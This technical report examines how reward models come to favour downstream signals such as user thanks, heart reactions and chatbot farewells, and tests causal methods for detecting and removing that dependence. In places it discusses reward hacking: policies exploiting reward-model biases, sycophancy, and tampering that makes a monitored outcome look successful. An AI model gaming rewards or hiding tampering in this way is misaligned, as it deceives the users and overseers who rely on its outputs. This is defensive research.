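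Another approach is to examine why the predictor expects to see the diamond, instead of when it computes the picture. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as separating cases where the diamond really stays from cases where tampering makes it seem to stay. Developers would look for the usual explanation of the picture in trusted cases and raise an alarm when that explanation no longer applied. In principle this would catch the robber, since hacking is an unusual reason for the picture however early it happens. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version that looked for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs across all layers. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, though the unfamiliar name may have made this easier. The center later considered, in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*,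 whether two mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart with a practical amount of computation.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tell the policy in each training prompt how reliable its evaluator is. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the policy has seen. In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user was a number s between 0.5 and 1.5, and the reward for correctly disagreeing was 1. With accurate descriptions of s in the prompts, the model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers when told that the evaluator was strict. Without descriptions, it endorsed 47.9%. Results varied a lot between runs, and three of the nine failed to overcome the model's original sycophancy.

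The contest organisers had objected to similar proposals in 2022 because a model might learn to simulate each evaluator it has seen, then behave badly when told about an evaluator better than any that could have produced its training data. This experiment doesn't fully test that objection, because honest disagreement already earned more reward than agreement in training whenever s was below 1. The model only had to continue a pattern its evaluators had rewarded, whereas in the vault it would have to report tampering that none of its evaluators could detect.

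## How to test whether a reward model relies on an effect

Developers can also look for a reversed dependency without examining a model's internal workings. They change one feature of a text and measure what else changes. For the farewells of Meta's chatbot, there are three things they might want to know:

| Question | Who or what gets the changed text | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward model use the farewell? | The reward model | The score |
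| Does the farewell cause the label? | Users | Their hearts |
| Does the farewell cause the outcome? | Users | Whether they got the help they needed |

### Does the reward model use the feature?

Comparing the average scores of replies with and without a farewell doesn't show whether a reward model relies on farewells. Replies with farewells differ from the others in many ways, such as coming at the end of conversations that went well, so a reward model that ignored farewells completely could still score those replies higher.

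An edit test scores two versions of the same reply, called a counterfactual pair, that differ only in the feature being tested. For example, a developer adds "Bye! Sending love!" to replies from the middle of conversations. The average change in score measures how much the phrase itself raises or lowers the score. Leng and colleagues ran this kind of test by appending confidence scores to replies.

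*DynaCF* (2026) makes surface features of the preferred answer more neutral, then records how much the gap between its score and the rejected answer's score changes and whether the ranking flips. Suppose removing a friendly tone shrinks the gap from 1.2 points to 0.3. Held-out accuracy would stay the same because the preferred answer still scores higher, but a policy could gain 0.9 points from tone alone.

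Edit tests also show whether a reward model favours or penalises an effect. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to school maths problems from about 171 words to 477. The old DeBERTa reward model preferred correct solutions to wrong ones more often when the correct ones were padded. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

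Developers can't rely on plausible guesses about what a reward model rewards. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked GPT-4o to explain why three reward models had scored one answer above another. They then added each suggested feature to the lower-scored answer and removed it from the higher-scored one. For only 35% to 38% of the explanations, both edits moved the score in the expected direction. This test is lenient, since irrelevant edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass it a quarter of the time. Requiring a minimum change in score as well would make the test stricter.

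*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes an automated search for biases in the leading Skywork reward model. One language model proposes features that seem common in high-scoring answers, and other language models add those features to answers or remove them. The method keeps features that raise the score but make answers worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 17 final candidates, 10 passed when tested on new prompts. One candidate was ending an answer to a programming question with "Hope this helps!" The search also found that the reward model often gives higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words. In a follow-up on questions about invented events, adding made-up details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

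### Rewriting twice

A program can add or delete a fixed phrase exactly. Changing something vaguer, such as warmth or complexity, requires a language model to rewrite the reply, and it usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting every reply twice. The first rewrite switches the feature, and the second switches it back. They then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original:

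- If the original has the feature, effect = R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite).
- If the original lacks it, effect = R(first rewrite) − R(second rewrite).

R is the reward model's score. In both cases, the formula subtracts the score of the text without the feature from the score of the text with it. The rewriter has processed both texts, so its usual side effects should cancel out on average.

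In one test, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be about zero. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked. These are the scores of two reviews:

| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
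| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the first review with its first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typos cause all of that difference. The double rewrite gives an effect of 0 for this review and −0.1 for the other. Across the data set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other estimates moved further from zero.

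For real reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, so part of the reported bias towards length may come from the way researchers measured it. One of the reward models was designed to reduce such biases in another, but its improvement on length was smaller when measured with RATE than with simple averages. The method is also cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

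Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimate is unbiased if the side effects of rewriting are the same whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature, and if they add to the score independently of the feature. The first condition could easily fail for farewells. A rewriter may make the whole reply warmer when it adds a goodbye, but not colder when it removes one. RATE's estimate for the farewell would then include some of the effect of warmth, so it is safer to have a program add a fixed phrase.

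A feature's effect on the reward can also differ between replies that have the feature and replies that lack it, so RATE estimates the two effects separately. For farewells, the estimate for replies that lack one matters more, because a policy that exploits the reward model will add farewells where they don't belong.

### Removing an input and replacing it

An edit test can also change the prompt or conversation that the reward model reads. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models that estimate whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. They deleted the question, replaced it with another problem's question, or changed its numbers. They also deleted the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

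Deleting the question changed the scores least. Swapping questions changed them more, and changing the numbers changed them the most of the three, especially on school maths problems. Removing all the working changed the scores more than removing the question or half the solution.

They then used the altered inputs to choose the best of several sampled solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of problems for two models that wrote solutions, each paired with a different reward model.

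| What the reward model read | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 66.5% |
| No question | 32.2% | 66.1% |
| No first half of solution | 32.2% | 65.5% |
| No second half of solution | 32.6% | 64.6% |
| Another problem's question | 24.0% | 65.4% |

Xu and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reward models score solutions more on coherence than on whether they solve the problem. A worked solution often repeats the numbers in the question, so deleting the question may remove little information. When given the wrong question, the reward model for Llama lost its entire benefit, so it did use the question when it had one.

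Developers can find out whether a reward model uses an input by replacing it, since deleting it only shows whether the model can work without it. To test for reliance on a user's thanks, they should replace "thanks, that worked" with "that didn't work", not only delete it.

### Does the feature cause the label?

An edit test can't show whether people react to a feature the way the reward model does, and the training data may not show it either. *RRM* (2024) gives the example of a data set in which 80% of the preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones. A reward model can get 80% accuracy on it by counting words, whether length swayed the raters or just accompanied something they liked. The paper proves that ordinary reward-model training can't always distinguish these two cases.

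In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave people and reward models the same kind of edited pairs. They used RATE's double rewrites to vary length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature and three human judgements per pair. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs for lists, which people also liked, but on over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

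Some disagreement between reward models and people is unavoidable, since two judges who each chose at random would disagree half the time. A more informative measure is how often each group preferred the version with more of the feature. These rates differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points, so reward models exaggerate some preferences or have preferences that people lack.

These raters compared two answers side by side. Someone who gives a heart sees one answer, in the middle of a conversation they care about. To find out whether farewells cause hearts, a company would have to add them at random to real conversations:

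1. Choose one reply at random for each user and delete any farewell the chatbot wrote.
2. Randomly leave the reply as it is, add a farewell, or add an equally warm phrase that doesn't say goodbye.
3. Record whether the reply gets a heart, and count the hearts in the whole conversation.

Comparing the farewell with the warm phrase separates the effect of saying goodbye from the effect of being friendly. Counting hearts across the whole conversation is necessary because a farewell might only attract a heart that the user would otherwise have given to another message.

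If p₁ is the heart rate without the farewell and p₂ the rate with it, the number of replies needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If a farewell doubled the share of Meta AI's replies that receive a heart, from 0.1% to 0.2%, detecting the rise would take about 23,500 replies per group. The two groups would receive roughly 24 and 47 hearts. Detecting a 28% rise from the same 0.1% would take about 228,000 replies per group, and a 10% rise about 1.6 million.

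These numbers are for one reply per user. If the company instead assigned whole users to a group and counted 20 replies from each, and the correlation between one user's replies were 0.05, it would need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many replies, or about 46,000 per group. Meta's test was still more than 20 times as large.

If the farewell doubled the rate of heart reactions, a reward model that scores the farewell highly would be predicting users' reactions correctly. If it made no difference, something else would have to explain the link between the farewell and heart reactions in the logs.

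### Does the feature cause the outcome?

Extra hearts don't show that users got more help. The same trial can test whether they did if the company also measures help in a way that the farewell can't influence directly. For programming help, it could run the user's code against tests. For other requests, it could check whether the user comes back with the same problem within a week, or have experts judge the answers with the closing phrases removed. A satisfaction survey straight after the farewell wouldn't work, because it would only record another reaction.

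Success is much more common than hearts, so this part of the trial doesn't need more users. With 23,500 users per group and a success rate around 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.9 percentage points. The two measurements can give four combinations of results:

| Adding the feature raises the label | Adding it raises the outcome | How a reward model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
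| Yes | Yes | Reward it |
| Yes | No | Ignore it, although people like it |
| No | Yes | Reward it, although people don't react to it |
| No | No | Ignore it |

A downstream signal that affects nobody's reaction belongs in the last row, but so does a feature that only shares a cause with the outcome. To tell them apart, developers have to change the outcome and see whether the feature changes too. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, users gave thanks after 60% of successes and 10% of failures. Suppose the company gives a random half of users a chatbot that succeeds 70% of the time instead of 50%. If success causes thanks, about 45% of those users should give thanks, compared with 35% of the others. If thanks only reflected something else, such as habitual politeness, the share should be the same in both halves. The two chatbots must be equally charming, since charm might win thanks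 by itself.

### What chat logs can't settle

Trials are slow and affect real users, so it would be convenient to find the direction of causation in existing logs. The same example shows why two variables aren't enough. Here are two accounts of how the logs arose:

- Half of the conversations succeed, and success then causes thanks at the rates given above.
- Users give thanks in 35% of conversations. The thanks then causes success, so that 86% of these conversations succeed, compared with 31% of the others.

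Both accounts produce 300 successes with thanks, 200 without, 50 failures with thanks and 450 without. But if the chatbot got thanks from everyone, the success rate would stay at 50% under the first account and rise to 86% under the second. No amount of observational data could show which account is right. According to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), this is true in general, because for any model in which X causes Y, there is a model in which Y causes X that produces the same data. *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes finding the direction of causation either by intervening or by assuming that a particular kind of formula relates causes to effects.

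*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij et al., 2014) tests methods that rely on such assumptions. One method assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, which usually can't also be true in the reverse direction. It was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, on 100 pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper also assumes that there is no common cause, selection or feedback, but chat logs are likely to contain all three.

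The order of events rules out some possible causes. A user's thanks at the end of a conversation can't have caused a repair earlier in it, and a heart reaction can't have caused the farewell it is attached to. But the order doesn't establish that the farewell caused the heart, because both may result from a good answer several messages before. The log also records when people wrote about something, which may differ from when it happened. A user who fixed the computer after the third message may only mention it after the sixth.

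### Features that never vary apart

Logs also provide little evidence for separating the effects of two features that nearly always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the requirement "latent positivity": every combination of the relevant features must have some chance of occurring. Complete answers are rarely short, so there is little evidence about how much people like answers that are both complete and short. If every farewell in a log comes at the end of a conversation, the log contains no evidence about how users react to an early one.

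They also calculate how quickly the evidence shrinks. If two features are normally distributed and the differences between answers have correlation ρ, then the share of comparisons in which one answer is ahead on one feature and behind on the other is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The two features favor different answers in 50% of comparisons when their correlation ρ is 0, but in only 14% when ρ is 0.9. The remaining comparisons provide little evidence about which feature matters more, because the same answer scores higher on both.

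Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's case study starts from a public Anthropic data set. Some people asked for help and judged which answer was more helpful, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was less harmful, so the type of prompt always matches the judge's aim. They used a version with synthetic labels added for the missing combinations, and trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons, varying the share of matching cases. The adversarial model in the table has a separate output for each aim, and its training penalises internal representations that reveal the judge's aim.

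| Matching cases in training | Plain model, matching test cases | Plain model, mismatched test cases | Adversarial model, mismatched test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

Accuracy on matching cases rose as the training data became less varied, so a developer who tested only on those cases would have seen an improvement. The adversarial model did better than the plain one on mismatched cases when as little as a tenth of the training data was mismatched, but slightly worse when none was. Changing the model could not make up for combinations that never appeared in the training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend collecting data deliberately, for instance by showing people two answers that differ in only one feature.

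To reveal a reversed dependency, someone has to set the signal to different values. Varied data alone is not enough, as the linear example with G and S showed.

### A check after light training

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects a policy trained with that model. The effect depends partly on how easily the policy can produce the feature. Developers can check by optimising the policy a little against the reward model and comparing how often features occur in its outputs before and after.

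The mildest version needs no training. The policy writes 16 replies to each prompt, and the reward model picks one. Meta's baseline used "bye" in 0.72% of messages. If each reply had that chance of containing the word, and the word didn't affect the reward model's scores, the chosen replies would contain it at the same rate. If the reward model always picked a reply with "bye" when there was one, the rate would be 1 − 0.9928¹⁶, or about 11%. Detecting a doubling to 1.44% would take about 3,200 prompts in each group, without involving users.

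Picking from samples can't reveal tricks that the policy rarely tries at first, so a short run of reinforcement learning is a useful second step. *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits reward models to correct particular biases, compared the original and edited rewards both when picking from samples and when training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It found less unnecessary length and flattery with the edited reward in both cases.

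This check can also find features that nobody thought to test. A developer can count how often each word and phrase appears in the chatbot's replies before and after training, then look at the largest changes. This would have caught the rise in "bye" at Meta. The comparison should include a policy trained the same way but without the suspect reward, since other parts of training also change how a chatbot writes. A feature that helps users should also become more common, so a large increase is a reason to run the trial on users.

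## Which causal remedies fit a reversed dependency

Suppose a trial shows that farewells win users' approval without helping them. The developers then know which feature to stop rewarding, but they still have to make the reward model ignore it. Researchers have borrowed several methods from causal inference to do this. Most assume that the misleading feature influences the label or shares a cause with it, whereas a downstream signal is an effect of the outcome. Some of the methods work for downstream signals anyway, and others make the problem worse.

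### Scores that don't respond to a nuisance

Several of these methods build on counterfactual invariance, which Veitch and colleagues defined for programs that classify text. Let Z be a nuisance, meaning something that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when the task is to predict a reviewer's rating. Let X(z) be the review the same person would have written if the genre had been z and nothing else had changed. A score f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

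f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Nobody can observe both versions of the review, so developers can't check this condition in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues therefore proved which observable patterns an invariant score must show. The pattern depends on how the data arose:

| How the data arose | What an invariant score must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Text causes label; a common cause links Z and the label | Independent of Z |
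| Text causes label; selection links Z and the label | Independent of Z among texts with the same label |
| Label causes text | Independent of Z among texts with the same label |

The selection case also requires that the part of the text influenced by Z adds nothing useful about the label.

Film reviews show why the label matters in the last row. Suppose reviewers praise 80% of romances and 40% of horror films. A perfect classifier then gives favourable scores to 80% of romance reviews and 40% of horror reviews. Its scores correlate with genre even though changing the genre would never change a score. Among favourable reviews alone, the scores are the same for both genres.

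The first row applies to "helpful" votes on product reviews. Suppose book reviews tend to be upbeat and their readers vote generously, while clothing reviews are gloomier and their readers vote sparingly. A score of writing quality alone can be equally high for upbeat and gloomy reviews. But a gloomy review that won a helpful vote was probably better written than an upbeat one that did, so among reviews with the same label, the score varies with mood.

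To enforce these patterns, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how different two sets of scores are. The MMD looks through a family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two sets, and it is zero when the two distributions match. For a nuisance with two values, the penalties are:

- marginal penalty = MMD(scores where Z = 0, scores where Z = 1)
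- conditional penalty = the same quantity, computed separately for each label and added up.

One test used clothing reviews, where the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Words such as "the" were replaced with "thexxxxx" more often at one rating than at the other. The altered words were then switched to measure how often the predicted rating changed. The conditional penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also made the predictions much less accurate. In a second data set where the label shaped the text, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to the nuisance than using no penalty did.

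Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee invariance. It compares whole groups of texts, so a score could respond to Z in individual texts while the groups still matched.

### A stable predictor can be unsafe to optimise

When the label causes the text, the useful evidence in the text is an effect of the label. For example, a reviewer writes "superb" because they liked the film. A genre-invariant classifier should still count that word as evidence, and can do so safely as long as it only reads reviews.

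Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant predictor for one data set is also the best for others. The link between genre and rating may change across these data sets, but the causal relationships must stay the same, including the tendency of satisfied reviewers to write "superb". If a film studio could edit reviews to raise their predicted ratings, it would break that relationship by adding "superb" to all of them. Policy training similarly disrupts the relationship between a downstream signal and its cause.

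*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* overlooks this possibility. It argues that features whose relationship with the outcome stays the same across environments are the causal ones, and recommends invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation of the data on which a single predictor is optimal in every environment. But stability alone doesn't establish that a feature is a cause. In the linear example at the start of this report, the outcome was G = X + e and the signal was S = G + u. Suppose the quality of explanations, X, varies much more in one data set than in another, while e and u have the same variances in both. The best prediction of G is then (1 − w)X + wS, with the same weight w in both data sets, even though S is an effect of the outcome. If users in one data set express thanks more erratically, w changes, and enough data sets of this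 kind could expose the problem.

Developers could instead treat S as the nuisance and apply one of the MMD penalties to it. Neither of the theorem's graphs describes this case, because the reward model's inputs include both a cause and an effect of the outcome. We can still work out what the penalties would do in an example where X and e have variance 1 and u has variance 0.1. Ordinary training then gives the score 0.09X + 0.91S.

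The marginal penalty requires a score unrelated to S. But good explanations lead to success, which leads to thanks, so X is itself related to S. The linear scores that satisfy the penalty are multiples of

X − 0.48S.

This score penalizes thanks. Improving the explanation by one unit also raises the signal S by one, so the score rises by only 0.52. Suppressing S by one unit, perhaps by ending the conversation before the user can say thanks, raises the score by 0.48.

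If the label is the true outcome, the conditional penalty gives exactly X, because once G is fixed, S varies only with the noise u, which is unrelated to X. If the label is instead a rating with as much noise as the signal, the penalty gives X − 0.24S. Conditional MMD therefore suits a downstream signal that developers can name, if they also have an accurate record of the outcome.

### Penalties in reward models

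Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied these penalties to reward models. In their graph, the nuisance influences the answer, the answer influences the preference label, and the nuisance also influences the label directly because raters are biased:

nuisance → answer → label, and nuisance → label.

They derive the marginal penalty from this. For a nuisance variable with many values, such as length, they sort the answers into bins and add up the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between every pair of bins. They also tried a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

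In the sycophancy test, the user suggests the correct answer to a question but expresses doubt. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one. They trained reward models on these pairs, then trained policies on the reward models' scores. Other tests covered sentiment classification and discrimination. The table shows selected results.

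| | No penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all 50 sampled replies contained the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Bias when a Yelp review mentions price (0 is best) | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention acting | 71.8% | 86.2% | 60.6% |
| Effect of demographic details on decisions (0 is best) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The sycophancy test doesn't match the researchers' graph. They chose the preferred answer before adding the phrase, so the label influenced the phrase, making it an artificial downstream signal. The labels were also accurate, because the preferred answer was the correct one. The conditional penalty did better, as it should under these conditions.

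However, the measure exaggerates how completely the penalty worked. A question on which 49 of 50 replies contained the phrase doesn't count towards the 19.8%. If every question had the same chance of producing the phrase, a figure of 19.8% would mean that about 97% of all replies still contained it. The true share could be much lower if questions differed, but it can't be calculated from the published figure.

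Neither penalty was consistently better in the other tests. The conditional penalty left less bias than the marginal one in eight of nine sentiment comparisons, but it made the classifier much less accurate on film reviews. Both penalties require developers to name the nuisance and measure it in every training answer.

### Generated comparisons

Other methods create new training pairs, so they don't need a list of every misleading feature. *RRM* starts from a graph in which the preference label depends on how well an answer fits its prompt and on the answers' "artifacts", such as length and formatting. The fit depends on the prompt and both answers, while the artifacts depend only on the answers. *RRM* aims to remove the arrow from artifacts to label.

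The method gives each prompt its two original answers and four answers borrowed from other prompts. It labels each original answer as better than each borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs, and labels any two borrowed answers as tied, which gives six more. Long or heavily formatted answers win and lose about equally often in the new pairs. After discarding pairs that a first reward model already handled well, the researchers had 2.4 million examples, up from 700,000.

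Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on its reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Policies trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters compared with 2,416.

The paper states that training on the extra pairs removes the arrow from artifacts to label. This seems too strong, because the original pairs remain in the training set, and training on them still rewards any artifact that is more common in preferred answers. The graph also sorts features by whether they depend on the prompt, not by whether they cause success. "Have a lovely day!" would fit almost any conversation, so the borrowed answers help balance it. But "I'm glad your printer works again!" fits only one kind of prompt, so the method would count it as part of a good answer.

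*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* keeps the idea of ties and adds pairs that differ in quality. Its method is called Crome. In its graph, an answer's causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, affect the true reward and its spurious ones do not. A language model lists the causal attributes for each question, and the method generates two kinds of pairs:

1. In causal pairs, a language model makes one attribute of an answer better or worse, for example by introducing a factual error. The better version wins.
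2. In neutral pairs, two answers appear under an unrelated question, and the label is a tie.

For a tie, the loss is

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when d is zero, so any gap between the two answers increases it.

Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B that compares two answers directly. Ordinary training on the same preference data scored 81.2%, and the researchers' own version of RRM scored 82.5%. The largest improvement over RRM was on safety questions, from 74.7% to 87.1%. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 ways of rewording or cluttering the text without changing its meaning. These are good results for style and wording, but they all come from fixed sets of answers, not from conversations in which success produces a signal.

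The theoretical argument for Crome excludes that case. It assumes that spurious attributes are not descendants of causal ones, which means that no chain of arrows leads from a causal attribute to a spurious one. A downstream signal violates this assumption:

clear instructions → solved problem → thanks.

The paper later acknowledges that changing a causal attribute can change a spurious one. A language model asked to improve a failed answer might also add a cheerful farewell, and training on the causal pair would then reward the farewell again. The paper recommends the unrelated-question pairs here because they require no rewriting. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model not to reward a farewell when neither answer addresses the question, but a flexible model could learn this and still reward farewells in relevant answers.

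A variant the researchers tested seems better suited to downstream signals. A language model rewrites the rejected answer with the preferred answer's content but in its original style, and the label is again a tie. The reward model then trains on relevant answers that are equally good and differ only in style. This variant had the highest accuracy on reworded text, while the unrelated-question pairs did best on RewardBench. The researchers warn that the rewritten content never matches perfectly.

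### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* changes the reward model instead of the data. An encoder divides the model's internal representation of an answer into two lists of numbers, one meant for causal factors and one for everything else. Only the causal list affects the score. During training, a second predictor learns to predict the preference from the non-causal list, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. A penalty limits how much information the causal list can hold. A decoder also learns to reconstruct the original representation from both lists, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

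The method is meant to remove the arrow from non-causal factors to the predicted reward, but nothing in the training checks what causes what. The method treats whatever helps to predict the label as causal. In the linear example, S is the best predictor, so training would put it in the causal list. The second predictor would strengthen this tendency, because the encoder has to remove anything predictive from the non-causal list.

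The method did better in experiments than this argument suggests. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. Choosing the answer with the prefix, and guessing when both or neither had it, would have been right on 80% of the training pairs, compared with the 71% an ordinary reward model reached on similar dialogue without the prefix. The method could therefore be expected to treat the prefix as causal. The researchers then tested the reward models on answers that had the prefix 30% of the time, whether preferred or rejected. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while the factored model's was only 1.7 points lower.

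The limit on information probably explains much of this, since InfoRM, an earlier method that has such a limit but doesn't split the representation, lost only 4.0 points. It's still unclear why a limit on information would remove such a useful predictor, so it would be risky to assume the same result for a natural signal like a user's thanks.

The improvement carried over to policy training on maths problems. Policies trained with the factored reward model answered 74.0% of familiar kinds of problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model. But correctness in these problems doesn't depend on a user's reaction, so the result provides little evidence about downstream signals.

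### Backdoor adjustment

The standard correction for a common cause is backdoor adjustment. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, applied it to reward models that score the individual steps of a maths solution. Their graph is

reasoning ← wording → score,

with a further arrow from the reasoning to the score. Wording here stands for features unrelated to correctness, such as stock phrases. To estimate the effect of the reasoning alone, they average over the possible wordings:

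E[Y | do(X)] = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z] P(Z = z).

Y is the score, X is the reasoning and Z is the wording. The sum runs over all values z.

The method finds the wording features by training sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then selects features whose activity differs between ordinary steps and wrong steps that the reward model scored highly. To score a new step, it sets these features to various values, computes a score for each value, and averages the scores, weighting each by how common its value is. Using the adjusted scores to guide the search for solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K.

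The adjustment formula is meant for common causes, so it would give the wrong effect for a downstream signal S. In the linear example, averaging 0.09X + 0.91S over the usual values of S leaves 0.09X plus a constant, so the estimated effect of X is 0.09 when the true effect is 1. But the policy can no longer gain by producing the signal, and the score still ranks answers by X. Developers could use the score if they rescaled it. Otherwise, a safety reward or KL penalty at its usual weight would overwhelm the small reward for real help.

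Song and colleagues select features by comparing scores with actual correctness, which could pick out effects as well as common causes. Their method could therefore remove a reversed dependency even though its graph doesn't describe one. The difficulty is getting enough verified failures, which is much easier in mathematics than in ordinary conversation.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

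In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward answers that reflect what the user asked for. In their graph, the prompt's intention and unrelated artifacts both shape the answer, but only the intention should affect the reward. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. A large error suggests that the answer has strayed from the prompt, and training in effect subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward.

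On RewardBench, a model built on Gemma 2 9B improved from 83.2% to 86.8%, but it did slightly worse on safety questions, where the right answer to a harmful request is often a refusal. Ranking answers by reconstruction error alone favoured the human-chosen answer in only 48.7% of pairs, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the error adds information the labels lack. They also acknowledge that it can favour answers that are on topic but false. An answer that mentions a specific sign of success has the same advantage, since "I'm glad your printer works again!" makes it easy to reconstruct a question about a printer.

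### Withholding what happens after the outcome

The simplest remedy for a downstream signal is to keep it out of the reward model's input. In the linear example, a reward model given only X learns the score X, which is correct.

This remedy makes predictions less accurate. With the variances used above, it raises the average squared error from 0.09 to 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, a reward model that uses only the user's thanks can correctly classify 75% of conversations as successes or failures, but without the thanks it can do no better than chance. Developers therefore have to decide on this remedy before they compare held-out accuracies.

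Cutting the transcript after the policy's reply removes the user's thanks but not the signals within the reply. A program can delete "Bye! Sending love!" from the training data and from new replies before they are scored, but the policy may then learn to write "Take care!" instead.

If developers have no record of the outcome, they can still use the withheld signal as a label by training the reward model to predict S from X. Since S = X + e + u, the best prediction is again X. The label is noisier than the true outcome, but with these variances the model needs only about 10% more data for the same precision. A user's thanks can therefore be a useful label even though it is dangerous as an input. This works only if replies influence the thanks solely by helping the user. It fails if the policy can also get thanks through flattery or a false claim of success, and it would fail for hearts if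 a farewell attracts them by itself.

### Randomising the signal in training

Developers can also leave the signal in the input but make it uninformative. They replace S in some training examples with a value taken from a randomly chosen example and keep the recorded outcome. The weights of the best linear prediction then depend on how many examples they change:

| Examples with a random signal | Weight on X | Weight on S |
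|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Half | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| All | 1.00 | 0 |

Randomising the signal in half of the examples removes most of the dependency, but a policy that can easily add a polite phrase could still exploit the remaining weight of 0.27. A neural network might also learn to detect implausible combinations, such as warm thanks after a useless answer, and keep relying on the signal in other examples. Randomising the signal in every example is therefore safer, and it reduces predictive accuracy as much as withholding the signal does.

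For pairwise data, developers can create a counterfactual pair by adding a farewell to a copy of a reply. They label the pair a tie and use Crome's tie loss to train the reward model to score both versions equally. This enforces counterfactual invariance on actual pairs of texts, so it avoids the gap that Veitch and colleagues found between matching groups and matching individual texts. The pairs also provide combinations that ordinary logs lack, such as good answers without a farewell and bad answers with one.

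Developers have to label the edited pairs as ties even if raters prefer the friendlier version, because asking people to judge them would bring back any liking for farewells unrelated to being helped. Developers therefore need good evidence that the feature doesn't improve the outcome before they randomise it, which may require a trial. Rewriting also has side effects, as in the RATE experiments, so a fixed phrase is easier to handle than a warm tone. A reward model that ignores farewells will also ignore appropriate ones, so this stage of training gives the policy no further incentive to say goodbye at the right moment.

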